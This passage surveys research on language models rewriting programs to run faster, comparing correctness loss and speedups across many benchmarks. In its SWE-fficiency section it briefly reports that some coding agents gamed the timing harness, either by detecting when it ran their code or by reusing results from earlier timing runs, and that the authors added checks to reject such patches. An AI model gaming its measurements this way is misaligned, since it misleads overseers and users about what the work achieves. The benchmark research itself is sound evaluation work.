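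Eight versions of the model first learned to predict one type of recorded information from a program and an input, then trained on PIE's pairs. They were correct on 11.97% to 15.49% of the test programs, compared with 18.75% for a version trained only on PIE's pairs. Four more versions received the recorded information as comments in the slow program. On a smaller test set, they were correct on 8.65% to 12.71% of the programs, compared with 12.06% for a version without the comments. Only one of the twelve versions was correct more often than its baseline, by less than one percentage point.

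The extra training did help the models write valid code. With one version, 89.19% of programs compiled, up from 78.65% for the baseline, but only 13.15% of its programs gave the right output on every test. Because CodeT5+ is so small, the experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would gain more from the same information.

### Explaining why the fast version is faster

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it better advice. *ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoning model to compare the slow and fast programs in PIE's 4,085 best pairs and explain what made the fast one faster. For each new program, the system looks up explanations of similar inefficiencies. It also applies fixed rules that detect known problems, such as a recursive function that repeatedly computes the same values. Both kinds of advice go into the prompt.

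Kim and colleagues considered PIE's test set too unbalanced across problems, so they used a balanced selection of 255 programs with ten tests each. Their results are not directly comparable with results on the full set, and ten tests are more likely to miss a fault than a hundred.

With one answer per program, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was correct on 33.61% of programs after a plain instruction and on 36.27% with the advice. This difference may be chance, since results varied by two to three points over ten trials. The advice had a much clearer effect on speed, raising percent optimized from 5.92% to 23.84% and the average speedup from 1.17× to 2.15×.

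Supplying similar pairs of programs without an explanation was less successful, raising the speedup to 1.52× but lowering percent correct to 29.69%. Step-by-step reasoning changed almost nothing, with 34.67% correct and a speedup of 1.16×. Such reasoning therefore does not always reduce correctness as much as it did for GPT-4, though here it brought no extra speed.

For stronger models, Kim and colleagues published only best-of-five results, including a speedup of 7.81× for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, produced a correct program less often with the advice than without it, while the larger models did so more often. These results suggest that a model has to be capable enough to use the advice.

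Researchers have continued to use PIE and its measures. *PerfCoder* (2025) reports results on all 978 test programs and treats percent optimized as more practical than percent correct, because a correct program may be no faster than the original. This preference is reasonable only if the user tests every generated program and discards those that fail.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PIE without its human solutions. In both training and testing, the model receives only the slow program and has to make it faster without changing its output. Training therefore needs no pairs of slow and fast programs, but it depends more heavily on the correctness check because the model has no human rewrite to imitate.

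## Experiments that ask the model to improve its answer again

*ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and Wang, 2024) tested how speed and correctness change when a model is told what is wrong with its first answer and asked for a better one.

Like PIE, their benchmark takes its programs from CodeNet, but it uses Python. The test set has 794 pairs of slow and fast solutions to 48 problems. As in PIE, many pairs share a problem, with an average of about 17 pairs per problem. The researchers discarded programs that failed their tests, so the model always starts from a working program.

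Each problem has about three public tests, taken from CodeNet, and an average of 20 private tests, taken from AlphaCode. The model may see its program's results on the public tests, while the private tests determine whether the final program is correct. The prompt asks for a program that is "functionally equivalent" to the original but runs faster and uses less memory. PIE's one-line prompt did not mention equivalence.

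### Comments, test results, or both

Waghjale and colleagues had each model optimize a program and then revise its answer, using one of three kinds of feedback:

- **Own comments:** the model criticizes its code in English, then rewrites the code to address the criticism.
- **Execution results:** the model sees only how its code did on the public tests, including time and memory for each test, or the error log if the code failed.
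- **Comments on results:** the model sees the execution results, writes a criticism based on them, then rewrites the code.

The table gives percent correct and average speedup.

| Model | First answer | Own comments | Execution results | Comments on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6%, 1.64× | 47.8%, 2.72× | 60.8%, 2.19× | 58.8%, 2.39× |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57.5%, 1.44× | 15.8%, 2.02× | 54.6%, 1.51× | 16.2%, 1.37× |
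| StarCoder2 15B | 49.4%, 1.49× | 26.7%, 1.55× | 39.5%, 1.49× | 26.1%, 2.13× |
| CodeGemma 7B | 42.5%, 1.43× | 15.1%, 2.08× | 33.2%, 1.59× | 29.8%, 1.54× |
| WizardCoder 13B | 34.2%, 1.58× | 8.5%, 2.16× | 20.9%, 1.60× | 18.3%, 2.90× |
| DeepSeekCoder 7B | 29.8%, 2.11× | 13.6%, 2.73× | 27.4%, 2.34× | 19.6%, 3.54× |

Revision lowered correctness for every model, whatever the feedback. The loss was smallest when the feedback was execution results. GPT-4o ended with about 46 fewer correct programs when it revised using those results, and about 149 fewer when it used its own comments.

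Waghjale and colleagues suggest that words convey an optimization strategy well but convey poorly whether a program is correct. Their prompts may also have contributed, because they ask the model to comment on why the code is "incorrect or inefficient" even when nothing is wrong with it, which could lead a model to "fix" working code. CodeLlama's results fit this explanation, since its correctness fell by only three points when it was given the execution results but by 41 points when it also had to write a criticism of them.

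The average speedups probably cover only correct programs. If they counted broken programs as 1×, as PIE does, the 8.5% of WizardCoder's programs that are correct would need an average speedup of nearly 15× to produce its figure of 2.16×. If the averages do exclude broken programs, counting GPT-4o's broken programs as 1× would give about 1.4× for its first answers, 1.8× after its own comments and 1.7× after execution results. The advantage of the model's own comments over execution results would then nearly disappear.

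Waghjale and colleagues also had DeepSeekCoder revise its code for one to four rounds. The code kept getting faster when the feedback was the model's own comments or execution results, but correctness kept falling with all three kinds of feedback, most slowly with execution results. This was only one model, and its first answers were the weakest of the six, but Coignion and colleagues saw a similar decline over four rounds with most of their methods.

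To test whether feedback is more useful when the starting program has a fault to repair, the researchers collected 157 programs that passed every public test but failed some private ones. CodeLlama repaired 36.9% of them when given execution results, up from 17.1% with a plain instruction. DeepSeekCoder improved by 2.5 points, CodeGemma did not improve, and StarCoder2 and WizardCoder did worse. Running the public tests could not reveal the faults in the original programs, because those programs already passed them.

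### An unchanged copy is always correct

ECCO's highest correctness figures came from fine-tuning. Waghjale and colleagues trained two models on pairs of slow and fast programs, with and without execution results for the slow program. They also trained the models to write a programmer's fastest solution to a problem after seeing three of that person's earlier submissions.

| Training data | CodeLlama 7B | DeepSeekCoder 7B |
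|---|---|---|
| Slow and fast programs | 43.0%, 1.11× | 42.1%, 1.11× |
| The same, with execution results | 45.0%, 1.41× | 43.0%, 1.16× |
| A programmer's earlier versions | 70.2%, 1.01× | 69.8%, 1.01× |
| No model: return the original unchanged | 100%, 1× | 100%, 1× |

Waghjale and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the best way to maintain correctness when editing programs, and that training on a programmer's history helps most. But the models trained on these histories broke 30% of the programs and made programs only 1% faster on average. Returning the original programs would have given nearly the same speed with no loss of correctness. The models probably scored well on correctness because they changed little, although we can't tell from the averages how many answers were copies.

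A correctness figure therefore means little without the speedup beside it, as GPT-4's results with the plain instruction on PIE also showed.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses a training reward in which a wrong program earns 0, a correct program earns its speedup, and a copy of the original earns 1. A rewrite with only a 10% chance of a correct 5× speedup therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than a copy would, whereas PIE's scoring favors the rewrite.

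### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. Waghjale and colleagues compared both versions of four models, with two examples of slow and fast programs in each prompt. The last column shows the tuned models' results with a plain instruction and no examples.

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, with examples | Tuned, plain instruction |
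|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 46.4%, 1.02× | 22.5%, 1.63× | 57.5%, 1.44× |
| DeepSeekCoder | 45.4%, 1.04× | 35.2%, 2.26× | 29.8%, 2.11× |
| CodeGemma | 48.2%, 1.01× | 43.9%, 1.07× | 42.5%, 1.43× |
| StarCoder2 | 41.5%, 1.03× | 49.8%, 1.70× | 49.4%, 1.49× |

The paper says that the base versions are correct much more often than the tuned versions but produce slower programs. This is true of CodeLlama and DeepSeekCoder, and to a lesser degree of CodeGemma. StarCoder2 is an exception, because its tuned version was correct more often and produced faster programs.

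The paper's explanation is that tuned models respond more to the request for speed, while base models mainly aim for correctness. Every tuned model produced faster programs than its base version, which is consistent with this, but the correctness figures are harder to explain this way. If the request for speed made tuned CodeLlama break programs, it should also have broken many when given only the plain instruction. Instead, 57.5% of its programs were correct with that instruction, more than for the base version. Its drop to 22.5% seems to come from the added examples.

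The prompt also requires equivalence, so following instructions closely should favor preserving behavior as much as gaining speed. The base models made programs at most 4% faster on average and still broke more than half of them. They may have mostly copied the original, with mistakes.

Larger models were not reliably more correct either. CodeLlama's 7B version kept 58.4% of programs correct and its 70B version kept 55.3%, while the speedup rose from 1.04× to 1.73×.

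### The same loops with newer models

ECCO tested models from 2023 and 2024. Later researchers have applied its refinement loops to newer models, but on benchmarks that start from a problem description, where some first drafts are wrong before the model is asked to improve them.

*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites results from LLM4EFFI for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. With ECCO's method, the model's share of correct programs on EvalPerf fell from 85.6% to 63.6%, while its efficiency score rose only from 80.9 to 82.2. On Mercury, correctness fell by five points and the efficiency score also fell.

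*EffiPair* (Hajizadeh and Jana, 2026) reran all three loops on three models. The table gives the share of programs that were correct on EvalPerf's 118 tasks.

| Model | First draft | Own comments | Execution results | Comments on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 82.2% | 61.0% | 67.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 85.6% | 70.3% | 83.1% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash (2026) | 82.2% | 80.5% | 83.9% | 75.4% |

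The two OpenAI models showed the same pattern as in ECCO. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash lost far fewer correct programs, and with execution results it gained two, a difference that could be chance in a single run. Hajizadeh and Jana also tested the models on Mercury and ENAMEL, giving nine combinations of model and benchmark. Correctness fell in eight of them with the model's own comments, in all nine with comments on results, and in four with execution results. On EvalPerf, none of the loops improved any model's efficiency score.

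### Keeping the best version so far

In ECCO's loops, a revision replaces the previous answer even if it is worse. The obvious fix is to keep the fastest version that has passed the tests so far.

EffiPair draws three drafts and shows the model two similar programs that differ in speed, so that the model can compare them to work out what to change. It then adds each revision to the pool of candidates. Over two rounds, the share of correct programs never fell in any of the nine combinations. When Hajizadeh and Jana stopped keeping earlier candidates, correctness sometimes rose and then dropped again. On EvalPerf, EffiPair selected candidates using about four test inputs per task, while the final tests used 285, so the result does not depend on selecting and scoring with the same small suite.

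In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) ran ten rounds of revision on 50 EffiBench tasks with Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while each round added about the same cost. They therefore recommend stopping once the expected gain from continuing is worth less than its cost. Their score can't show correctness loss, because a failed revision earns 0 and the loop keeps the earlier version.

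Emami and colleagues also accepted a revision only if it passed a set of tests. After five rounds, running time had fallen by less than 5% for eight of their 11 models. They report only one correctness figure per model, so the effect of the revisions on correctness is unknown.

Large gains sometimes come late. *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes an image-processing program whose speedup stayed at 1.71× for two rounds, rose to 2.09× in the next and then jumped to 9.45× when the model removed temporary storage and extra copying. But the same paper found that, for three other methods, more rounds did not necessarily make code faster.

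When most first drafts fail, revision can raise correctness and lower the average speedup, the opposite of its effect in ECCO. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, followed GEAK, an agent system running on DeepSeek-V3.2, as it revised GPU kernels. The share of correct kernels rose from 18.2% to 30.7%, while the average speedup of the correct ones fell from 1.58× to 1.44×. Much of that fall came from including newly repaired kernels in the average, since these averaged only 1.16× after the first revision. Most edits fixed errors or changed nothing substantial, and few were attempts at optimization.

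Training can also reward correctness and speed together, and the results depend heavily on how the reward combines them. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write contest programs. With a reward for speed alone, the model produced no correct programs. With separate rewards for correctness and speed, which still gave fast but wrong programs some reward, 35.8% were correct. When a program had to be both correct and fast to earn the reward, 46.2% were correct, and 31.3% were correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions. Training for correctness alone on the same tests gave 46.9% and 20.6% on those two measures, so the combined reward increased speed with almost no loss of correctness. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, got a similar result with Qwen3-32B on PerfCodeBench. When they rewarded speed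 only if the program was correct, 54.6% of programs were correct and 46.4% were both correct and faster than the baseline, compared with 50.0% and 31.7% for a correctness reward. Earlier, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Optimise*, had improved both correctness and speed by training on pairs of passing and failing programs and pairs of quick and slow ones, but running times fell by at most 6%. All three groups trained models to write new programs, so their results don't show how often such a model would break a working one.

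## Tests on high-performance code and whole repositories

Contest programs are short, and each reads an input and prints an answer. Much of the code people want to speed up is harder to change safely. A scientific program may spend hours in a few loops over large arrays, where the order of the steps matters. A function in a software library may have many callers that rely on its exact behavior. Since 2025, researchers have tested models on both kinds of code.

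### Scientific programs and a compiler-based tool

*Do Large Language Models Understand Performance Optimization?* (Cui, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models released in 2024 (OpenAI's o1, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5) with Codee, a conventional optimization tool. Codee uses the compiler framework LLVM to check source code for performance problems from a fixed catalog, and suggests a change for each one it finds. Neither Codee nor the models could run the code they were changing.

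Cui and colleagues used 20 short C and C++ programs typical of scientific computing, such as matrix multiplication and the simulation of heat on a chip. For each program, they asked for one change to the ordinary single-core code, then for four more changes, and separately for a version that runs on many cores. They counted an answer as correct if the code was complete, compiled and gave the same output as the original, usually on the program's built-in input.

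| Correct programs | Codee | o1 | Llama 3.2 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Four more changes | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Many-core version | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All three | 100% | 90% | 65% | 65% |

Half of the models' 48 failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results. In the other half, the model returned no usable code 19 times, returned code that did not compile 3 times, and ignored the instructions twice. o1 produced wrong results 3 times in 60, Llama 3.2 did so 10 times, and Claude 3.5 did so 11 times. Wrong results matter most in practice, because a programmer would notice missing code at once.

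The four extra changes in the second row started from the code produced in the first task, so the two rows are not separate samples. A program that was already broken stayed broken. Cui and colleagues kept the fastest correct version of the four, which should have helped the models.

All 60 of Codee's programs were correct because it relies on the kind of analysis that compilers use to decide whether a change is safe. But the result also depended on people's work. Codee makes some changes automatically and only recommends others, which two graduate students made by hand. Experienced performance engineers checked the results.

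With the GCC compiler, Codee's average speedup was still close to o1's after one change (1.48× against 1.50×) and for the many-core versions (4.75× against 5.01×). The gap was wider after the extra changes (1.71× against 2.07×). These averages count a failed program as unchanged, as PIE does. o1 made one program 9.8 times faster by replacing a linear search with a binary search, a change of algorithm that a tool with a fixed catalog is unlikely to propose.

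Cui and colleagues also gave o1 measurements of where larger programs spent their time and let it revise the code in several rounds. Its first version of an equation solver ran 8.22 times faster on 16 threads with the same output, while Codee's version ran 5.46 times faster. The next two rounds slowed o1's version to about 4.5 times the original speed, so keeping the best version so far would have helped here too.

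### Systems code in six languages

PerfCodeBench tests a wider range of code, including text parsing, compression, database operations and GPU kernels. In May 2026, Jing and colleagues published results for 20 models. Each model received the slow baseline program, the rule for judging correctness and a request to make the program faster while keeping it correct. The models had one attempt each and could not compile or run their answers.

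GPT-5.4 had the highest share of correct answers, at 71.25%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 (70.55%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69.36%) and GPT-5 (61.81%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best open model, at 54.48%. GPT-5.4's answers were both correct and faster than the baseline on 66.72% of tasks, so nearly all of its correct answers improved speed.

The other 28.75% of GPT-5.4's answers include programs that did not compile, crashed or gave wrong output. Jing and colleagues do not publish separate figures for these failures, so the share that ran without crashing but gave wrong output is unknown.

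Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with optimization. Kimi K2.6 was correct on 3.94% of tasks, compared with 36.03% for the older Kimi K2. Qwen3.6-27B was correct on 4.26%, compared with 32.09% for a related model of similar size. The prompt required a complete source file inside a strict data format, and a model that often got the format wrong or ran out of space would fail almost every task.

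The programming language made a large difference. The table gives averages for six of the stronger models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5, the two Claude models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

| Language | Share of tasks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.8% | 85.5% |
| Java | 9.5% | 77.3% |
| Go | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| C++ | 58.6% | 74.7% |
| C | 8.7% | 45.2% |
| CUDA (for NVIDIA graphics processors) | 6.7% | 10.5% |

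GPT-5.4 was correct on only 2.4% of the CUDA tasks, or about three of 125, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was correct on 18.4%. A CUDA programmer must divide work among thousands of threads and coordinate their memory use, which creates more chances for error. The test setup may also have lowered the scores. In one CUDA example that Jing and colleagues give, the human reference program exceeded the time limit, and a correct answer from a model could have failed for the same reason.

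The scores by language do not quite match the overall scores. Weighted by each language's share of tasks, they average about 69% across the six models, while the overall scores average 62%. Many tasks are also variants of one template with different input sizes, so a single misunderstanding can cause several failures. The ranking of the languages, particularly the low position of C and CUDA, is more reliable than the exact percentages.

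### SWE-fficiency and its covering tests

In a large codebase, a coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands over many steps) first has to find the slow code. SWE-fficiency tests this on nine Python libraries: astropy, dask, matplotlib, numpy, pandas, scikit-learn, scipy, sympy and xarray. The agent gets a library's whole codebase and a short script that runs slowly, and has to speed up the script by editing the library.

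Ma and colleagues took their 498 tasks from pull requests, which are edits that programmers submit to a project for approval. They used only pull requests that improved speed and did not change the project's tests, because an edit that changes tests may also change what the code does. The existing tests should therefore pass before and after the optimization.

A patch is checked with the tests that cover the code the expert changed, which are found by two methods. The first runs the project's test suite with a tool that records which lines each test executes, leaving out lines that ran only because Python was loading a file. The second traces the functions and classes that each test refers to, directly or through other code. A test counts as covering if either method connects it to something in the expert's patch, and every task must have at least one such test. The average task has about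 54,000, and the most for any task is 222,000.

This is a far more demanding check than the hundred or so tests per problem in PIE. However, the expert's patch determines which tests count, and models often edit other code. More than 68% of the experts' speedup came from functions that the model never touched. If a model breaks a function that none of the chosen tests use, its patch still passes. This is probably uncommon with so many tests per task, but it makes the failure rates more likely to be too low than too high.

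The table shows results for 15 models, each given one attempt per task. All of them used OpenHands, an open-source program that gives a model a file editor and a command line.

| Model | Fails tests | Correct but slower than the original | Correct and faster than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 15% | 4% | 38% |
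| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 46% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 19% | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 5% | 37% |
| Kimi K2-0905 | 26% | 11% | 19% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33% | 13% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 12% | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Opus broke tests in about 45 of the 498 tasks, and GPT-5 mini did so in about 224. GPT-5 mini had solved 62.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark, so its skill at fixing bugs did not guarantee that it could optimize code without breaking it.

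As on PIE, the models that broke the least code also generally beat the expert most often.

All these failures happened even though the agents could run tests before submitting. Ma and colleagues gave them the commands to rebuild each project and run any test file, and allowed three hours and up to 100 actions per task. The agents had to work out which of tens of thousands of tests were relevant, so they may have run only a few. Agents that fell short of the expert's speed typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, so they could have done more.

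During development of the benchmark, some agents exploited the timing harness by detecting when it was running their code or by saving results from one timing run to use in the next. Ma and colleagues added checks that reject such patches.

### Three other ways to check a patch

Other benchmarks of whole codebases use different tests, which affects what their failure rates mean. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from ten codebases. A language model wrote the tests, each of which runs a realistic workload, such as generating text with the program llama.cpp, and passes if the output matches that of the original code. Shetty and colleagues confirmed that the tests pass on the expert's version, then reviewed the tasks by hand and removed those with weak tests.

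The agent produced a correct patch, regardless of speed, on 70% of the tasks with Claude 4.0 and 45% with o4-mini. Most of these patches were too slow. Even with Claude 4.0, the agent produced a patch that was correct and reached at least 95% of the expert's speed on fewer than 5% of the tasks.

These losses are larger than most of those in SWE-fficiency, but the models are older and the tasks are different. About 60% of the experts' solutions in GSO involve languages other than Python, such as C. Shetty and colleagues found that agents often avoided low-level code or introduced fatal errors into it, which is consistent with the low score for C in PerfCodeBench. GSO's tests compare results on the workload that the agent is trying to speed up, so they are less likely than SWE-fficiency's to detect damage to other uses of the same function.

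SWE-Perf is a 2025 benchmark of 140 tasks whose instructions name the functions to optimize. It uses a project's own unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) to check both whether a patch is correct and how fast it is. A patch that works well only on the inputs in those tests would therefore pass both checks. SWE-fficiency avoids this by measuring speed with a separate script.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) also tests correctness and performance separately. Its 102 tasks come from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. It checks correctness with the project's unit tests for the function in question, and measures speed and memory use on several inputs of different sizes. The typical task has only ten unit tests, so its correctness check is much lighter than SWE-fficiency's.

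Six models each gave a single answer per task, working from either the files the expert had edited or files found by a text search. Three of the models then worked as agents for up to 50 steps. The instructions in every case were to keep behavior and outputs exactly the same. In the table, "applied" means the model's edits fitted the existing files, and every percentage is a share of all 102 tasks.

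| Model | Right files: applied | Right files: passed | Searched files: passed | Agent: applied | Agent: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 79.4% | 68.6% | 90.2% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2% | 72.5% | 55.9% | 96.1% | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97.1% | 55.9% | 39.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 93.1% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 100% | 94.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 45.1% | 23.5% | 8.8% | – | – |
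| Kimi K2.5 | 30.4% | 18.6% | 11.8% | – | – |

A patch that fails to apply cannot break the code, so the loss of correctness is the difference between the share of patches that applied and the share that passed. When the models were given the right files and gave a single answer, this difference was 16 points for GPT-5.2 and 43 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash. As agents, the same two models lost only five and six points respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 12. Kimi K2.5 failed mainly because the text it tried to replace usually did not match the file exactly, as required.

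An agent can read more of the codebase, run its changes and fix what it breaks, which probably accounts for much of the improvement. But the agents' edits also rarely affected performance, and a small, harmless edit will pass nearly every test. After allowing for measurement noise, Sarıkayak and colleagues found that the agents had a clear effect on running time in only 15% to 18% of the tasks, compared with 93% for the experts' patches.

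SWE-Opt and SWE-fficiency both tested GPT-5.2, with very different results for speed. In SWE-fficiency, 86% of the model's patches were correct and faster than the original code. There the agent could run and time the script that determined its score. In SWE-Opt, it had only a description of the slow operation, also had to reduce memory use, and got credit only for effects at least twice as large as the noise. Being able to measure the slow code may have encouraged bolder changes in SWE-fficiency. GPT-5.2 also failed tests more often there, on 11% of the tasks, compared with a loss of five points as an agent in SWE-Opt. Bolder changes could explain the difference, but so could SWE-fficiency's much larger set of tests.

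### Sixty-five tasks from Java projects

More information about the problem might also help a model avoid mistakes. *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements* (Yi, Gay and Leitner, 2025) tested this on 65 past optimizations from four Java projects: the messaging system Kafka, the networking library Netty, the database engine Presto and RoaringBitmap, a library for compressed sets of numbers.

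o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received four kinds of prompt. The basic prompt contained the code, its unit tests and a request to make the code faster without changing what it does. The others added a description of the performance problem, the benchmark code that would measure the result, or both. Each model tried each prompt three times per task, for 1,560 attempts in all.

When a patch had the wrong format, did not compile or failed its tests, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three times for a compilation or test failure. Even with these retries, only 964 patches (62%) passed.

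| Added to the prompt | Passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passed, o4-mini | Measured patches more than 1.5× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 59% | 21% |
| Problem description | 66% | 53% | 38% |
| Benchmark code | 69% | 56% | 28% |
| Both | 67% | 60% | 41% |

The extra information about what was slow helped the models choose better optimizations but had almost no effect on correctness. For the two models together, the share of patches that passed stayed between 59% and 63%, while the share of large speedups nearly doubled when the prompt contained both the description and the benchmark.

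Some of the patches that passed the unit tests failed to compile with the benchmark code, possibly because the model had changed the name or inputs of a method that the benchmark calls, which would break other callers too. Yi and colleagues report 809 measured patches, but this total seems to include 43 by the original developers. Without those, the models produced 766 measurable patches, so about half of the models' attempts failed at some stage.

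Two-thirds of the failed attempts came from 22 of the 65 tasks, where none of the 24 attempts at each task led to a patch that the researchers could measure. This may be why neither the hints nor the repair rounds made much difference. If a task is too hard for a model, a better description of the slow code won't necessarily help it write a correct replacement.

Both models date from the first half of 2025, and neither worked as an agent. The closest comparison is with the single answers in SWE-Opt, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not repair their patches either. They passed more often than these two models, but on Python code.

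### Whether failures are falling

SWE-fficiency provides the cleanest comparison between older and newer models because both attempted the same tasks with the same tools. The share of patches that failed tests fell from 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 39% to 25% for the smaller Flash versions. It also fell from 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 19% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 15% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 9% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and from 18% for GPT-5 to 11% for GPT-5.2. In all five pairs, the newer model also beat the expert's speed more often, so attempting less optimization does not explain the lower failure rates.

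All of those models are now at least a generation old. The newest figures come from *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark that Zeng, Liu and Lin published in November 2026. Eighteen of its tasks start from a real library, such as the cryptography library BoringSSL or the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed the fast versions of certain functions, leaving code that is correct but slow. The agent speeds up one group of functions at a time, in five to eight steps, and each step continues from the code it wrote before.

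The correctness check generates new inputs for each step, and the agent never sees them in advance. In 16 of the 18 tasks, the output must match the original bit for bit, while the other two allow a stated tolerance. The check also covers the functions that the agent optimized in earlier steps.

Nine models ran every task four times, which gave 4,068 steps. The output was correct in 94.3% of them.

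| Model | Steps with correct output | Median speedup of correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.6% | 4.7× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.7% | 4.7× |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97.6% | 3.8× |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 97.1% | 3.0× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.1% | 3.4× |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.5% | 3.5× |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92.5% | 3.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.4% | 3.6× |
| Grok 4.7 | 86.5% | 2.9× |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong output in about two of its 452 steps, and Grok 4.7 in about 61. The number of separate mistakes may be smaller, because an error that an agent doesn't fix can also make later steps fail. Of the correct steps, 98.2% made the code faster, so the agents were not avoiding errors by leaving the code unchanged.

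These percentages can't be read as a continuation of the SWE-fficiency results, because the tasks are different. A function that encrypts data or converts text has one exact output for each input. The agent can compare its work against the slow version, and it has instructions for checking and timing that work. In a library such as pandas, it is much harder to know everything that callers depend on. The later results do suggest that current agents can rewrite low-level C and C++ code and usually preserve its output when the correct output is clear.

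Zeng and colleagues found that these models fell short more often on speed than on correctness. The target for each step was the speedup of a reference solution. Of the steps that did not earn full credit, 88.2% had correct output but missed the target.

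## Checking optimized code on thousands of generated inputs

Zeng and colleagues tested each step of *Multi-step SWE* on newly generated inputs. Most earlier studies used fixed test suites, which can miss faults, so their figures for correctness loss may be too low. Differential fuzzing, which compares the old and new programs on many generated inputs, can show how much loss those suites missed.

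Compiler developers have long used the unoptimized version of a program to check the optimized one. *Differential Testing of a Verification Framework for Compiler Optimizations* (Utting, Webb and Hayes, 2022) describes this practice in GraalVM, a Java compiler. Many GraalVM tests run a method without optimization, store the result, then check that the optimized version gives the same result. Programmers choose the inputs for these tests instead of generating them with a fuzzer.

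### From permitted inputs to a verdict

Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, built a differential fuzzing system for Python that works in four steps:

1. Work out which inputs are permitted. GPT-4 reads an example input and a description of the task, then writes rules for valid inputs, which a person checks. If a function takes a sorted list and its length, the rules must keep the list sorted and the length accurate.
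2. Generate inputs that follow the rules. A fuzzer called Atheris starts with a few valid inputs and changes them repeatedly.
3. Run both programs on every input. Dristi and Dwyer used 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a complete program, which takes longer to run.
4. Compare the outputs. The 2025 system recorded the share that matched. In a later study, Dristi and Dwyer called two programs non-equivalent at the first mismatch.

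Badly generated inputs can cause false alarms. *FuzzyFlow* (Schaad, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2023) used fuzzing to test optimizations that engineers had written for scientific programs. If a fuzzer changes an array's size parameter but not the array itself, the program may crash even though the optimization is sound. The sizes still need to vary, though. One of the paper's examples processes a matrix in blocks of 32 and reads outside it whenever the matrix size is not a multiple of 32, so tests with sizes of 64, 128 and 1,024 would miss the fault.

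A mismatch on a permitted input proves that two programs are not equivalent, but fuzzing only samples the inputs and can miss a difference. Suppose two programs differ on one in 1,000 inputs that the fuzzer might generate. If the inputs are independent, the chance of missing the difference is about 37% with 1,000 inputs (0.999^1000) and about 14% with 2,000. More inputs do not help if they all come from the wrong range, as with the summing program.

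*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) replaced the manual check with automatic ones. A language model writes the input generator, and the tool confirms that the original program can handle the inputs. For a binary search, the generator produced sorted lists of distinct integers and a target that was only sometimes in the list. These inputs can't reveal whether a rewrite handles duplicates differently from the original.

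The benchmarks' own tests had already shown that some pairs of independently written programs behave differently. DIFUZZI detected 92% of these pairs, so fuzzing missed some differences that ordinary tests had caught. DIFUZZI compares only returned or printed results, so it also misses changes to files or shared data.

### Six models and 4,368 rewrites

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (February 2026), Dristi and Dwyer applied the method to code that language models had rewritten. The original programs were reference solutions from three sets of Python coding tasks: 164 functions from HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS.

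Six models rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, producing 4,368 rewrites. The optimization prompt included the instruction "If you cannot safely optimize, output the original program/function unchanged", and the simplification prompt had a matching instruction.

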